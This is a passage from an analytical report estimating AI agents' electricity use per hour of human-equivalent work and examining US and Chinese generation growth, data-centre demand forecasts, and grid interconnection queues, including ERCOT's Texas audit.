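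| Delegated work at OpenAI | Success rate | Energy per accepted result, relative to one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Checking training runs | 79% | 1.3 times |
| Tasks of 2 to 4 human hours, March | 23% | 4.3 times |
| Tasks of 2 to 4 human hours, October | 46% | 2.2 times |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 human hours, March | 13% | 7.7 times |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 human hours, October | 35% | 2.9 times |
| Complex code for running models | 25% | 4 times |

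If each attempt used the same amount of electricity, the higher success rate alone would have halved the energy per accepted two-to-four-hour task between March and October. Better models may not be the only reason the rate rose, because the mix of tasks also changed. Researchers may have learned which tasks to give to AI.

Failures are easy to miss when an agent reports that it has finished. In the tests described in *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026), Mistral Small 24B finished working on every goal but succeeded on only 76% of them. Dividing its electricity use by finished goals instead of successful ones understates the electricity used per success by about a quarter.

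Checking an AI's work uses little electricity, but it takes human time, which reduces the time the AI saves. Suppose an agent attempts 100 three-hour tasks and succeeds at 46, and a person spends 20 minutes checking each attempt. The agent has done 138 hours of accepted work and the checker has spent 33 hours, for a net saving of 105 hours. The energy per hour saved is therefore about a third higher than the energy per worker-hour-equivalent. Many tasks also need human help along the way. In an earlier report with the same main title, published in September, OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

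### Longer tasks and harder work

The number of tokens can grow much faster than the length of the job. If the agent in the earlier 100-step example took 200 steps, it would re-read 19.9 million tokens, four times as many for twice the work. Agents can limit this growth by summarizing their notes, or by splitting a job among sub-agents that each start with a short context. Epoch AI's estimate for an eight-hour day, which multiplies the figure for a one-hour task by eight, could therefore be too high or too low.

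Longer tasks also make the conversion to human hours harder to measure, because someone has to know how long a person would take, and paying professionals to spend days on a test is expensive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. OpenAI estimates how long each of its tasks would have taken a person instead of timing people.

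OpenAI's researchers do hard work, and their employer sets few limits on their AI use. In October the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August, and according to Udinmwen the heaviest users reached $23,000. At about $1 per million tokens, $2,400 buys 2.4 billion tokens, at least 80 times what an analyst workday takes. That price is for a competitor's model, so the token count could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. At 50 to 70 Wh per million tokens, the median researcher's use takes 120 to 170 kWh a day.

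How much human work this electricity replaces depends on how the comparison is made. The agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. Three conversions are possible:

- If an hour of running time equals an hour of human work, the energy is 2.6 to 3.7 kWh per worker-hour-equivalent.
- If agents work about eight times as fast as people, as in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, and 46% of their work succeeds, it is 0.7 to 1.0 kWh.
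- In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months of access to the best agents. If six people with agents are worth ten without, each person's agents add about five hours of work a day, and the energy is 23 to 32 kWh per hour.

The third figure is based on a hypothetical question, and researchers who do not pay for their tokens have little reason to limit their use. It still shows how far the energy per hour can rise when people use agents as heavily as they like on work whose speed is limited by human judgment. The Rundown AI notes that running time is a poor measure of the quality of the agents' output, and some of the researchers complained of "AI slop".

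### Energy per worker-hour-equivalent

For ordinary computer work, two largely separate calculations give similar answers.

An analyst's workday takes 7 to 30 million tokens, and coding agents appear to use 50 to 70 Wh per million, based on their logs. Watershed's factors give about 67 Wh per million for SemiAnalysis's mix of tokens, which is within that range. The total is 350 Wh (7 × 50) to 2,100 Wh (30 × 70) a day, or 0.04 to 0.26 kWh per hour over an eight-hour day.

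An agent's running time gives one estimate of its energy use. A task that takes a person an hour requires 100,000 to 1 million output tokens, which an agent writes in 0.93 to 9.3 hours at 30 tokens a second. The AA-AgentPerf test found that NVIDIA's GB300 system uses about 16 watts per agent at that speed, so the task uses 0.015 to 0.15 kWh. Including the rest of the server and the building roughly doubles this, to between 0.03 and 0.3 kWh.

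The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first calculation assumes few output tokens and older chips, while the second assumes many output tokens and a new, fully loaded system. If matching an hour of an analyst's work takes only 3,000 to 12,000 output tokens, the second method would give less than 0.002 kWh for the chips. That would be too low, because the method counts only the time an agent spends writing, and an agent also spends much of its time reading its context and waiting for tools.

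Several other figures can be put on the same scale:

| Basis | kWh per hour of human work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nishball and colleagues: tokens per analyst workday | 0.04 to 0.26 | Examples chosen by the company; failures may be missing |
| Epoch AI: output tokens per timed task, on new chips | 0.03 to 0.3 | Unclear which tokens the count includes |
| Zeinali and colleagues: metered electricity per hour saved | 0.07 | One model, and only the main components |
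| caseymilkweed: half an H100-hour per expert hour | 0.5 | Prices stand in for chip time |
| RE-Bench: tokens per eight-hour run, with caching | 0.18 to 0.26 | A run may not match eight expert hours |
| RE-Bench: the same run without caching | 1.3 | Commercial agents now use caching |

*TokWatt* (2026), a database of published energy estimates, gives 150 Wh for one task delegated to an agent, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. Zeinali and colleagues measured a similar 120 Wh per task. The database also gives 2.15 kWh for a developer's day with coding agents, exactly halfway between Couch's 1.3 kWh and Hausfather's 3.0 kWh, so this figure probably comes from the same two logs and adds no new evidence.

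A reasonable range for computer work that agents already do fairly well is 0.03 to 0.6 kWh per worker-hour-equivalent. The low end is the running-time calculation, including the whole building. The high end is the top of the token calculation, 0.26 kWh, multiplied by 2.2 to account for a 46% success rate. The 0.25 kWh in the one-gigawatt example is toward the upper part of this range. Research at the limit of what agents can do probably takes 1 kWh or more. The range is for 2026 and could change quickly, because newer chips lower it while longer and more ambitious tasks raise it. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* suggests watching whether average use stays between the low millions and the low tens of millions of tokens per human workday.

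### The energy a person uses

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses 0.02 kWh in an hour of work. AI uses between about one and thirty times as much energy for the same work. But the brain also uses energy outside working hours. Dividing its energy use over a full 168-hour week by 40 hours of work raises the figure to 0.084 kWh per hour of work, which is within the range for AI. Including food and the rest of the body would raise it further.

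Counting everything a worker consumes gives a much larger total. The supplement to *Per-task energy and water demands of artificial intelligence inference* puts the average energy use behind an American adult's whole way of life at 6,666 watts. The largest items are driving (1,563 watts), flying (1,553) and food (1,200). Dividing a full week of this energy use by 40 working hours gives 28 kWh per working hour, which is about 45 times the top of the range for AI and 930 times the bottom. Only the highest OpenAI figure, from the survey, is close to 28 kWh.

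This comparison depends on counting the energy for holidays, home heating and 20,000 miles of flying a year as energy used for work. Most of the total is fuel rather than electricity. Electricity at home accounts for 548 watts, or about 2.3 kWh per working hour.

A worker who loses a job to AI still eats, heats a home and visits relatives, so almost none of that energy becomes available for data centers. The worker might stop commuting and using electricity at a desk. If a third of the driving in the study were commuting, ending it would save about 4,600 kWh of gasoline a year, more than the 60 to 1,200 kWh that AI would need to do 2,000 hours of the work. But a data center can't run on the saved gasoline, and the saving disappears if the person finds another job that requires a similar commute. Turning off a laptop and monitor that draw 50 watts would save 0.05 kWh per hour, which matches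 AI's use only near the bottom of its range.

Nearly all the electricity for AI work is therefore new demand on the grid. At 0.25 kWh per hour of human work, AI doing the work of one full-time employee uses 500 kWh a year, about a tenth of what the adult in that study uses at home.

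## How fast electricity generation has grown

AI can use more electricity if power systems generate more or if AI takes a larger share of what they generate. The long record of electricity generation gives some idea of how fast a large country can increase it when it needs to.

### The United States since 1950

American power plants generated about 330 TWh in 1950 and about 1,530 TWh in 1970, according to federal statistics. Output grew by nearly 8% a year, doubling about every nine years, as industry expanded and households bought refrigerators and air conditioners. Growth slowed after the oil crises of the 1970s. It averaged about 3% a year between 1970 and 2000, and generation reached about 3,800 TWh in 2000.

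Growth in US electricity generation almost stopped after about 2005, because heavy industry used less power, and more efficient lights and appliances offset population growth. *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey by the energy research group Ember, puts average growth in demand from 2015 to 2024 at 0.6% a year. Demand rose by 132 TWh in 2024 and 131 TWh in 2025, about 3% each year, and reached 4,536 TWh. Data centers caused part of the rise, as did cold weather in early 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects demand to grow around 2% a year through 2030, with data centers causing about half of the growth, according to PV Tech's *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in ‘new era’ for energy, says IEA*.

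The flat years left the industry short of experience. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, said utilities "got out of practice on building new infrastructure" (Arshad 2026, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*).

### China and the world

China generated roughly 1,350 TWh in 2000, less than a tenth of the world total. By 2015 its demand had reached 5,802 TWh, growth of about 10% a year. Demand then grew 6.2% a year to 10,573 TWh in 2025, a third of the world total and more than twice US demand. It rose by 503 TWh in 2025 alone, nearly four times the US increase. Growth has been uneven, and in 2015, during an industrial slowdown, China added only 19 TWh.

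World electricity demand was 31,779 TWh in 2025. The table compares recent yearly increases with the IEA's forecast. It also converts each figure to the constant power draw that would use the same energy over a year, which is easier to compare with data centers.

| Year | Increase in world demand | Equivalent constant draw | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,536 TWh (the record) | 175 GW | Rebound from the pandemic recession |
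| 2024 | 1,265 TWh | 144 GW | Heat waves and a leap day |
| 2025 | 849 TWh | 97 GW | Slower industrial growth, especially in China |
| 2026 to 2030 | About 1,100 TWh a year | 126 GW | IEA forecast |

The forecast in the last row comes from Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. For 2025, the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives an increase in generation of just over 850 TWh, nearly the same as Ember's. The two organizations' totals for 2025 differ more, probably because Ember includes electricity that power plants use themselves or that power lines lose. The IEA's total is 28,600 TWh, from its *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*.

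Weather and the calendar made the slowdown between 2024 and 2025 look larger than it was. After adjusting for both, Fulghum and colleagues found underlying growth of about 3.3% in 2024 and 3% in 2025. Data centers probably added around 60 TWh in 2025, or 7% of the world's increase, slightly less than electric vehicles added.

### Nameplate capacity and delivered energy

A power plant's nameplate capacity is its maximum power output, in gigawatts. The energy it delivers over a year also depends on its capacity factor, which is its average output as a fraction of that maximum.

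A 1 GW solar farm in the United States averages about 25% of its maximum output because of nights, clouds and low winter sun, so it delivers about 2.2 TWh a year. A combined-cycle gas plant, which uses the waste heat from a gas turbine to drive a second turbine, typically averages about 60%. At 1 GW of capacity, it delivers about 5.3 TWh a year, and could deliver more than 7 TWh if its owner ran it nearly all the time. A data center drawing a constant 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year. Four of these solar farms would produce that much, but the data center would still need batteries or another source of power at night.

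US developers added a record 58 GW of generating capacity in 2002, 57 GW of it gas, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) in *half of new electric generating capacity will come from solar* (2025). In August 2025, developers expected to break that record by adding 64 GW that year. They added 53 GW, the most since 2002, and planned 86 GW for 2026, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). If they complete the same fraction of their plans as in 2025, they will add about 71 GW in 2026.

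Most of the planned capacity is solar panels and batteries, so the 86 GW would generate much less electricity than 86 GW of gas plants. The next table shows the estimated yearly output from the EIA's plans, using typical capacity factors.

| Planned for 2026 | Nameplate capacity | Assumed capacity factor | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 GW | 25% | 95 TWh |
| Batteries | 24 GW | They store energy and generate none | 0 |
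| Wind | 11.8 GW | 35% | 36 TWh |
| Gas, combined-cycle | 3.3 GW | 60% | 17 TWh |
| Gas, mostly turbines for peak hours | 3.0 GW | 10% | 3 TWh |
| Total | 85.5 GW | | About 150 TWh |

The total equals a constant supply of 17 GW, or about 3.3% of American demand in 2025. The 57 GW of gas plants from 2002 could have generated twice as much, about 300 TWh a year, at a 60% capacity factor. But many of them ran far less than that at first because developers had built more than customers needed.

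The same gap appears in China's much larger program. China installed 378 GW of solar panels and 119 GW of wind turbines in 2025, and its generation from the two sources rose by 474 TWh, or about 1 TWh for each new gigawatt. (Ember measures solar capacity at the panels, which gives a higher number than the EIA's measure at the grid connection.)

Countries can also get more electricity from plants they already have. American coal plants generated 85 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, mainly because gas had become more expensive, while gas plants generated 63 TWh less. In Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026), scenarios with more data centers have hardly any extra capacity by 2030 because there is too little time to build it. Existing gas and coal plants run longer and meet 55 to 85% of the additional demand. This can only go so far, since plants that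 already run most of the year can't run much longer.

### What data centers use now

For much of the 2010s, data centers did far more computing without using much more electricity. *Powering Intelligence* (2025), a report by the utility-funded American research institute EPRI, attributes this to efficiency gains. Electricity use has since begun to grow quickly, rising 20% in a year to about 500 TWh worldwide in 2025, according to BloombergNEF figures in City AM's *Data centres to consume tenth of global power by 2050*. The same figures put data center capacity at 84 GW, which implies that data centers drew 68% of their capacity on average, close to the 0.7 in the one-gigawatt example.

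A 2025 IEA study projects that data centers will use about 945 TWh a year by 2030. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reports that demand from centers designed for AI will more than quadruple over the same period. The IEA study also estimates that American data centers used about 45% of the electricity consumed by data centers worldwide in 2024, and Chinese ones about 25%. The table gives rounded figures.

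| | Latest estimate | Share of all electricity | IEA projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 500 TWh (2025) | 1.6% | 945 TWh |
| United States | 185 TWh (2024) | 4% | 425 TWh |
| China | 100 TWh (2024) | 1% | 275 TWh |

Data centers worldwide used about 415 TWh of electricity in 2024. The United States and China account for nearly 80% of the projected growth from that level, the same share that Columbia Business School (2026) gives.

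Litowitz and colleagues put the electricity used by American AI in 2024 at 65 TWh, which is about a third of the country's data-center use and 1.5% of all its electricity. In a separate projection with Epoch AI, EPRI put AI's power needs at about 100 GW in 2030. At 70% utilization, that would be 613 TWh a year, or about two-thirds of what the IEA expects all data centers in the world to use. The two projections can both be right only if AI's share of data-center electricity roughly doubles from the American level of 2024.

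### Why the forecasts disagree

Forecasts of US data center power demand have risen quickly. S&P Global (2025) forecast that data centers would need 134 GW in 2030, and within a year S&P Global (2026) forecast 152 GW of capacity, up from 62 GW in March 2026. According to *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026), BloombergNEF's forecast for 2035 rose from about 78 GW in April 2025 to 106 GW that December and 194 GW in July 2026. Data centers would use a fifth of the country's power in 2035.

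Some analysts think such numbers are too high. The consulting firm London Economics (2025) found that forecasts tend to be too high, partly because developers ask several utilities to connect the same project and the forecasts may count it more than once. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) tracks more than 350 announced campuses of over 100 megawatts each. The institute expects developers to build half of them, and half of those to reach their planned power, so only a quarter of the planned capacity would go into use.

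Short-term forecasts, however, have recently been too low. In June 2025, S&P expected American data centers to need 58 GW by the end of the year. They needed 64.4 GW, up 25% in a year and nearly triple the 2020 level (S&P Global). The overstatement that London Economics and Uptime describe applies mainly to projects that developers have announced but not yet built, which matter more in forecasts for 2030 and beyond.

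The forecasts also measure different things. If data centers had drawn 64.4 GW all year, they would have used 564 TWh, an eighth of American electricity and about three times the IEA's estimate for 2024. The 64.4 GW must therefore be closer to a maximum than an average, and it includes cryptocurrency mining. Moody's Ratings estimates that the data-center boom requires 45 GW of new generation through 2030, over 30 GW of it from gas (The Straits Times, 2026, *America’s AI boom needs $140b in new power plants*). S&P expects data-center capacity to grow by twice as much, 90 GW. Both estimates could be right, because data centers rarely draw their full capacity and existing plants can run longer.

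The forecasts differ less in energy terms. Rabobank's *Data centers are building a parallel energy system in the US* forecasts about 300 TWh of additional data-center demand by 2030, the largest five-year increase for the American grid since the 1980s. At the IEA's rate of 2% a year, American demand would grow by about 470 TWh over five years, with data centers accounting for half, or 235 TWh. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* forecasts a 17% rise in total US use of grid electricity, or about 770 TWh, but that total includes new factories and the electrification of other sectors.

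McKinsey's *Powering AI* estimates that data centers are being built at a pace that requires almost 30 GW of power a year. At 70% utilization, that capacity would use about 184 TWh a year, more than the country's total demand grew in 2025. Much of it therefore can't be running yet.

### Where "19% against 2%" comes from

The headline of Arshad's November 2026 article in Fortune contrasts 19% annual growth in data-center power demand with 2% annual growth in the grid. The figures come from an analysis by the insurance broker Howden, which Lisay (2026) had reported ten days earlier in *Data center power demand is outpacing the grid tenfold*. Both are averages since 2000, not current growth rates. The 19% is growth in the power supplied to data centers, and the 2% is growth in the capacity of the American grid.

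Growth of 19% a year for 25 years is a 77-fold increase, which is too much for electricity use. American data centers used about 80 TWh in 2018, or 1.9% of the country's electricity. If they used about 5% in 2025, or 225 TWh, a 77-fold increase would mean that they used only 3 TWh in 2000. ITPro's *Data center power demand to triple in US off AI boom* reports that their use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, which would make it 6 TWh in 2005. It would then have had to grow more than tenfold by 2018, even though the move to cloud computing held growth down for part of that time. Howden's figures may instead reflect the capacity of large commercial data centers, which were rare in 2000, when most companies kept servers in their own offices.

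The 2% annual growth rate implies that grid capacity grew 64% in 25 years, but American electricity use rose only about a fifth over the same period. Much of the new capacity was wind and solar, which deliver less energy per gigawatt, and many older plants now run fewer hours.

Howden's ratio compares two growth rates, but TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* misread it as demand exceeding supply tenfold. Data centers took only about 5% of grid capacity in 2025. Howden calculated that to hold that share until 2030, they would have to get up to 58% of their power, about 110 GW, from off-grid sources, which the firm considers unlikely. That implies a total of about 190 GW, so Howden must have assumed growth of about 24% a year from 2025's 64 GW. At the 19% average, the total would be about 154 GW, close to S&P's forecast.

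### How a small sector can outgrow its supply

A sector can grow much faster than total supply for years because it takes a larger share of the total. Its share multiplies each year by

(1 + growth of the sector) / (1 + growth of supply).

Suppose AI uses 1% of a country's electricity, and its use grows 50% a year while total supply grows 3%. AI's share then grows by a factor of 1.5 / 1.03 = 1.456 each year and passes 20% after eight years. In the table, total supply starts at 100 units.

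| Year | Total supply | AI | Everyone else | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 1.0 | 99.0 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 106.1 | 2.3 | 103.8 | 2.1% |
| 4 | 112.6 | 5.1 | 107.5 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 115.9 | 7.6 | 108.3 | 6.6% |
| 6 | 119.4 | 11.4 | 108.0 | 9.5% |
| 8 | 126.7 | 25.6 | 101.1 | 20.2% |

Other customers can use more electricity each year until about year five, when AI's share of the supply reaches 6%. At that point, AI's 50% annual growth uses up the whole 3% annual increase in supply. After that, AI can keep growing at that pace only if supply grows faster or other customers use less. If supply kept growing 3% a year, other customers would be using 7% less by year eight than at their peak. Rising prices could cause that cut, but it would hurt many households and factories.

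Once AI uses 20% of electricity, its room to grow by taking a larger share shrinks quickly. If all other use stays constant and AI's use still grows 50% a year, total supply has to grow 10% in the ninth year, 13.6% in the tenth and 18% in the eleventh. The required rate approaches 50% as AI comes to use nearly all the supply. Generation grew about 8% a year in the United States in the 1950s and 1960s, and about 10% a year in China between 2000 and 2015. The American rate would be too slow from the ninth year and the Chinese rate from the tenth. If supply kept growing only 3% a year and AI's share stayed at 20%, growth in AI's electricity use would drop from 50% to 3% a year.

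AI's electricity use would probably slow before it got that far. In the table, a whole country's power is a single pool, but a region whose grid is already full can reach a limit sooner.

### The same arithmetic for the United States and China

Data centers use a larger share of electricity in the United States than they do worldwide. If they use about 5% of the country's electricity and their use grows 25% a year while supply grows 3%, they will need all of the added supply once their share reaches 12%, about four and a half years later. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has projected that they could reach 12% as early as 2028. On these assumptions, around the end of the decade, either American data centers would have to grow more slowly or the country's electricity supply would have to grow by more than 3% a year.

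The IEA's figures imply that data-center electricity demand will grow about 14% a year worldwide, compared with 3.6% for all electricity demand. At those rates, data centers would take about 25 years to reach 20% of the total. BloombergNEF expects a faster rise, with data-center demand quadrupling by 2035 to make up 7% of world consumption (*Powering the Data Center Boom*, 2026).

Data centers started from a smaller share of electricity use in China than in the United States, and China's generation is growing faster. The IEA projects that Chinese data centers' consumption will rise by about 30 TWh a year to 2030, which is 6% of the generation China added in 2025. 100 GW of AI would use 613 TWh a year, about as much as China added in 2024 and nearly five times what the United States added in 2025.

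*AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes David Fishman, an expert on China's power sector, as saying that China adds more electricity each year than Germany consumes. Germany uses roughly 500 TWh a year, so this was true in 2024 and just about true in 2025, but not in 2015. Fishman also said that China's reserve margin, the capacity beyond what customers need at peak times, has never fallen below 80 to 100%, compared with about 15% on American regional grids. If that margin counts wind and solar at their full rated capacity, it overstates how much spare power China has on a windless evening. But he also pointed to idle coal plants, which can run whenever operators need them.

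Fishman attributes the difference between Chinese and American growth partly to who pays for power plants. The Chinese state finances plants ahead of demand and accepts that some will prove unnecessary. American projects depend on private investors, who usually want their money back within three to five years, while a power project can take ten years to build and pay off. Large American technology companies can wait longer than most investors, and some now finance generation themselves, but a new power plant or data center still needs a grid connection unless the plant supplies the data center directly.

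## Connecting new power plants and data centers to the grid

Electricity from a new power plant spreads over every path to its customers, so a solar farm can overload a line two counties away. A large data center can pull down the voltage for its neighbors. Before either connects, engineers simulate the network with it added and work out which lines and equipment are too small. In much of the United States, this work is done by a regional grid operator, which runs the transmission network for many utilities, and elsewhere by the local utility.

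### Connecting a power plant

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, standardized the procedure in 2003. Developers built fewer and larger plants then, as Seel (2025) points out in *Queued Up*. A request goes through six steps:

1. Application. The developer files an interconnection request, pays a deposit and proves that it controls the land. The project then joins the queue.
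2. Studies. Engineers test how the plant would affect the network on hot afternoons, after the loss of a major line and during short circuits.
3. Cost. The operator estimates the price of the upgrades and divides it among the projects that need them. In most regions the developers pay.
4. Agreement. The developer and the owner of the lines sign an interconnection agreement, a contract that sets out the upgrades, the payments and the dates.
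5. Construction. The developer builds the plant while the line owner builds the upgrades.
6. Switching on. The operator tests the plant at low output, then allows it to sell power.

Many projects end at the third step. According to PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues*, connection costs averaged $243 per kilowatt for solar and $218 for onshore wind. Connecting a 100-megawatt solar farm would cost about $24 million, roughly a sixth of what the farm costs to build. If the developer withdraws, the remaining projects have to cover the cost of any shared upgrade. Some of those then withdraw too, and the engineers have to redo their studies.

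FERC tried to break this cycle with Order No. 2023. Operators used to study requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Under the order, they study projects in groups, called clusters, and favor those that have land and money. Advanced Energy United (2026), a clean-energy industry group, describes this approach as "first ready, first served." An operator has 150 days for a cluster study. The whole process, including the application window, one restudy and a detailed design study, should take a little over a year and a half.

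Projects now leaving the queue took much longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compiles the queues of the country's seven regional operators and 50 other areas, which together cover about 98% of the country's generation. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of the laboratory's July 2026 findings, the median time from request to agreement in 2025 was well over three years, and the median time from request to operation was more than five. Many of these projects applied before the reform, so the figures are a poor test of it. The data company Interconnection.fyi, which works with the laboratory, found in *Queues Are Healing* (2026) that the time to reach operation had begun to fall in 2026.

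### Connecting a data center

There is no national procedure for connecting large loads. The developer applies to the utility that owns the local wires, and the utility checks whether its lines and substations can carry the extra power. Engineers also study what would happen if the data center suddenly stopped drawing power. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to their backup generators, and the grid lost 1,500 megawatts of demand within moments. Operators had to cut generation quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far.

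The developer usually pays for the substation and line that serve only its site. It also posts security, which is money it forfeits if it cancels after the utility has started building. The utility spreads the cost of strengthening the shared network over all its customers. If a data center never opens, or closes early, the other customers keep paying for lines they do not need.

A utility can connect a data center quickly where it has spare capacity, but elsewhere the wait is much longer than the 18 to 24 months it takes to build one. Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, warned in 2024 that the largest new data centers could wait up to seven years. In July 2026, Virginia's chief energy officer asked regulators to have Dominion study large loads in groups instead of one by one, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*.

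After construction, the data center still needs approval to draw power. In Texas, for example, the developer files a separate request with the grid operator before switching on. Large sites then typically raise their demand in stages over several years.

### Why queue size measures neither supply nor demand

By Berkeley Lab's count, American developers were waiting to connect 2,061 GW of power plants and batteries at the end of 2025, about one and a half times the capacity of all plants now operating. The total was 10% lower than a year earlier and well below the peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023.

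| Type | Waiting at the end of 2025 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 773 GW | −19% |
| Storage | 749 GW | −16% |
| Gas | 253 GW | +86% |
| Wind | 220 GW | −19% |

Developers will never build most of the capacity in the current queue. Of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020, they had withdrawn 75% by the end of 2025, and only 13% was operating. More than 40% of projects that sign an interconnection agreement later withdraw. If developers built 13% of the current queue over five years, they would add about 54 GW a year. Interconnection.fyi's *2024 to 2025 queue changes* counted a similar 50 GW entering operation in 2025, along with 481 GW of new requests and 733 GW of withdrawals.

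The queue of projects waiting to connect to a grid can change greatly in size while the power supply stays almost the same. In PJM, the grid that serves about 65 million people between New Jersey and Chicago, the active queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026 (S&P Global, 2026). PJM had stopped taking new requests in 2022 to clear its backlog, and in the meantime developers withdrew 158 GW of solar and 101 GW of batteries. When PJM started its new process, 715 projects totaling more than 200 GW qualified for the first round of studies.

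There are so many unbuilt projects because a place in the queue costs little and can be worth a lot. A developer who does not know which site will have the cheapest connection can apply at five and keep one. London Economics pointed out that data center developers do the same.

In 2025, the utility AEP Ohio won approval for a tariff that requires new data centers to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. Requests then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some of the developers who left may have had real projects that could not meet the terms, but a drop of more than half in a booming market suggests that many had no real project. Other states are adopting such tariffs, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*.

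### The Texas queue

Oncor owns the power lines in Dallas–Fort Worth and much of the rest of Texas. As of November 2026, data centers had asked it for 293 GW of power, according to WBAP's *Oncor Eyes Bigger Texas Grid Buildout* (2026). The most its customers have ever drawn at once is 33.3 GW, reached in 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *Sempra Q3 2026*, 2026).

Oncor's documents support the larger number. *House State Affairs Interim Hearing on Data Centers* (Lloyd, 2026), a set of slides for a state House hearing in April, lists 255 GW of data center requests from 384 applications, an average of about 660 megawatts each. By the end of June the total was about 282 GW (Oncor, 2026). Requests had grown by 38 GW in seven months, which is more than the utility's record peak demand.

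Data centers with 293 GW of capacity would use about 1,800 TWh a year at 70% utilization. That is 40% of the electricity Americans used in 2025 and about twice S&P's forecasts for all U.S. data centers in 2030. Most of these requested data centers can't be built in one utility's territory.

In mid-2025, Oncor had signed agreements for 9 GW and considered another 30 GW "high confidence", Utility Dive reported, while its full queue was already many times larger. Adding even 39 GW would more than double the utility's peak. In August 2026, Oncor held about $5.9 billion in collateral from customers. That averages about $20 per kilowatt across the 298 GW of industrial and data center requests in its queue, and less if the power plants that also posted collateral are counted. At that rate, a gigawatt data center would post about $20 million for a chance at the power, which is little compared with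 the tens of billions of dollars it costs with its chips.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, has been trying to identify which proposed projects are real. Until this year, it relied on studies of one project at a time, and a company could join the line by filling out an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. In one 11-month period, the demand under study rose from just under 72 GW to over 200 GW (Henry (2026), in *Large Load Update*). In June 2026, state regulators approved a single study of many projects at once, which ERCOT calls Batch Zero, for loads of 75 MW or more.

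*Batch Study Update* (2026) lays out the stages of ERCOT's study. ERCOT first decides which projects qualify, then simulates the whole system with them and offers each one a number of megawatts. To keep its allocation, a developer must make a financial commitment. ERCOT then reruns the study with only the committed projects and uses the result to plan new lines.

Not all of the requests qualified. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas (2026), gave legislators a preliminary count in *ERCOT Update*, using data from July 28:

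| Status | Projects | Requested power |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW |
| Eligible, type not yet decided | 49 | 25 GW |
| Eligible for an allocation | 127 | 114 GW |
| Removed for lack of a dynamic model | 47 | 20 GW |
| No qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW |
| Total | 688 | 498 GW |

Base load is mostly projects that passed an earlier study, and ERCOT includes it in the starting conditions of the new study. The projects in the third row share whatever additional load the network can carry in each year from 2028 to 2032. A dynamic model simulates how a site's equipment behaves in the seconds after a fault like the one in Virginia. More than half of the requested power had no qualifying study, but the eligible 205 GW is still more than twice ERCOT's highest demand to date, 91.1 GW in July 2026.

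On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause in new data center connections until ERCOT had audited the projects. The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of load and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Lawyers at the firm Gibson Dunn write in *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that the order is not a moratorium on development, although any project that fails the audit "must be denied" a connection. Whether or not the order is a moratorium, a few months without approval costs a developer with a finished building about the same.

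On September 3, ERCOT told the utilities how it had provisionally classified each project. A project can lose its place if the developer fails verification or doesn't correct faults in its dynamic model, or if regulators refuse an exception that it needs (ERCOT, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification*, 2026). Developers have to answer ERCOT's questions about eligibility and swear to the answers (ERCOT, *Large Load Integration*). ERCOT expected to finish the audit by December (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). The pause in new data center permits could affect ERCOT's next long-term demand forecast (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, 2026).

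Power producers have reason to want high forecasts, since expected demand raises the value of their plants. Yet in November, James Burke, chief executive of the power company Vistra, said that load queues "were overstated across the country and especially in ERCOT" because of speculation by developers (Howland (2026), in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*).

### Lines, transformers and turbines

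A signed agreement still leaves the equipment to buy and build. The slowest part is usually the long-distance transmission line. Grid Strategies has counted the miles of new line completed each year at 345 kilovolts or more, the voltages that carry power between regions:

| Period | New high-voltage miles per year |
|---|---|
| 2010 to 2014 | 1,700 |
| 2015 to 2019 | 925 |
| 2020 to 2023 | 350 |
| 2024 | About 320 |

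The United States built 55 miles of new high-voltage transmission lines in 2023. Utilities still spend heavily on transmission, but much of the money goes to replacing old equipment and to shorter local lines, which need fewer permits and less agreement between states.

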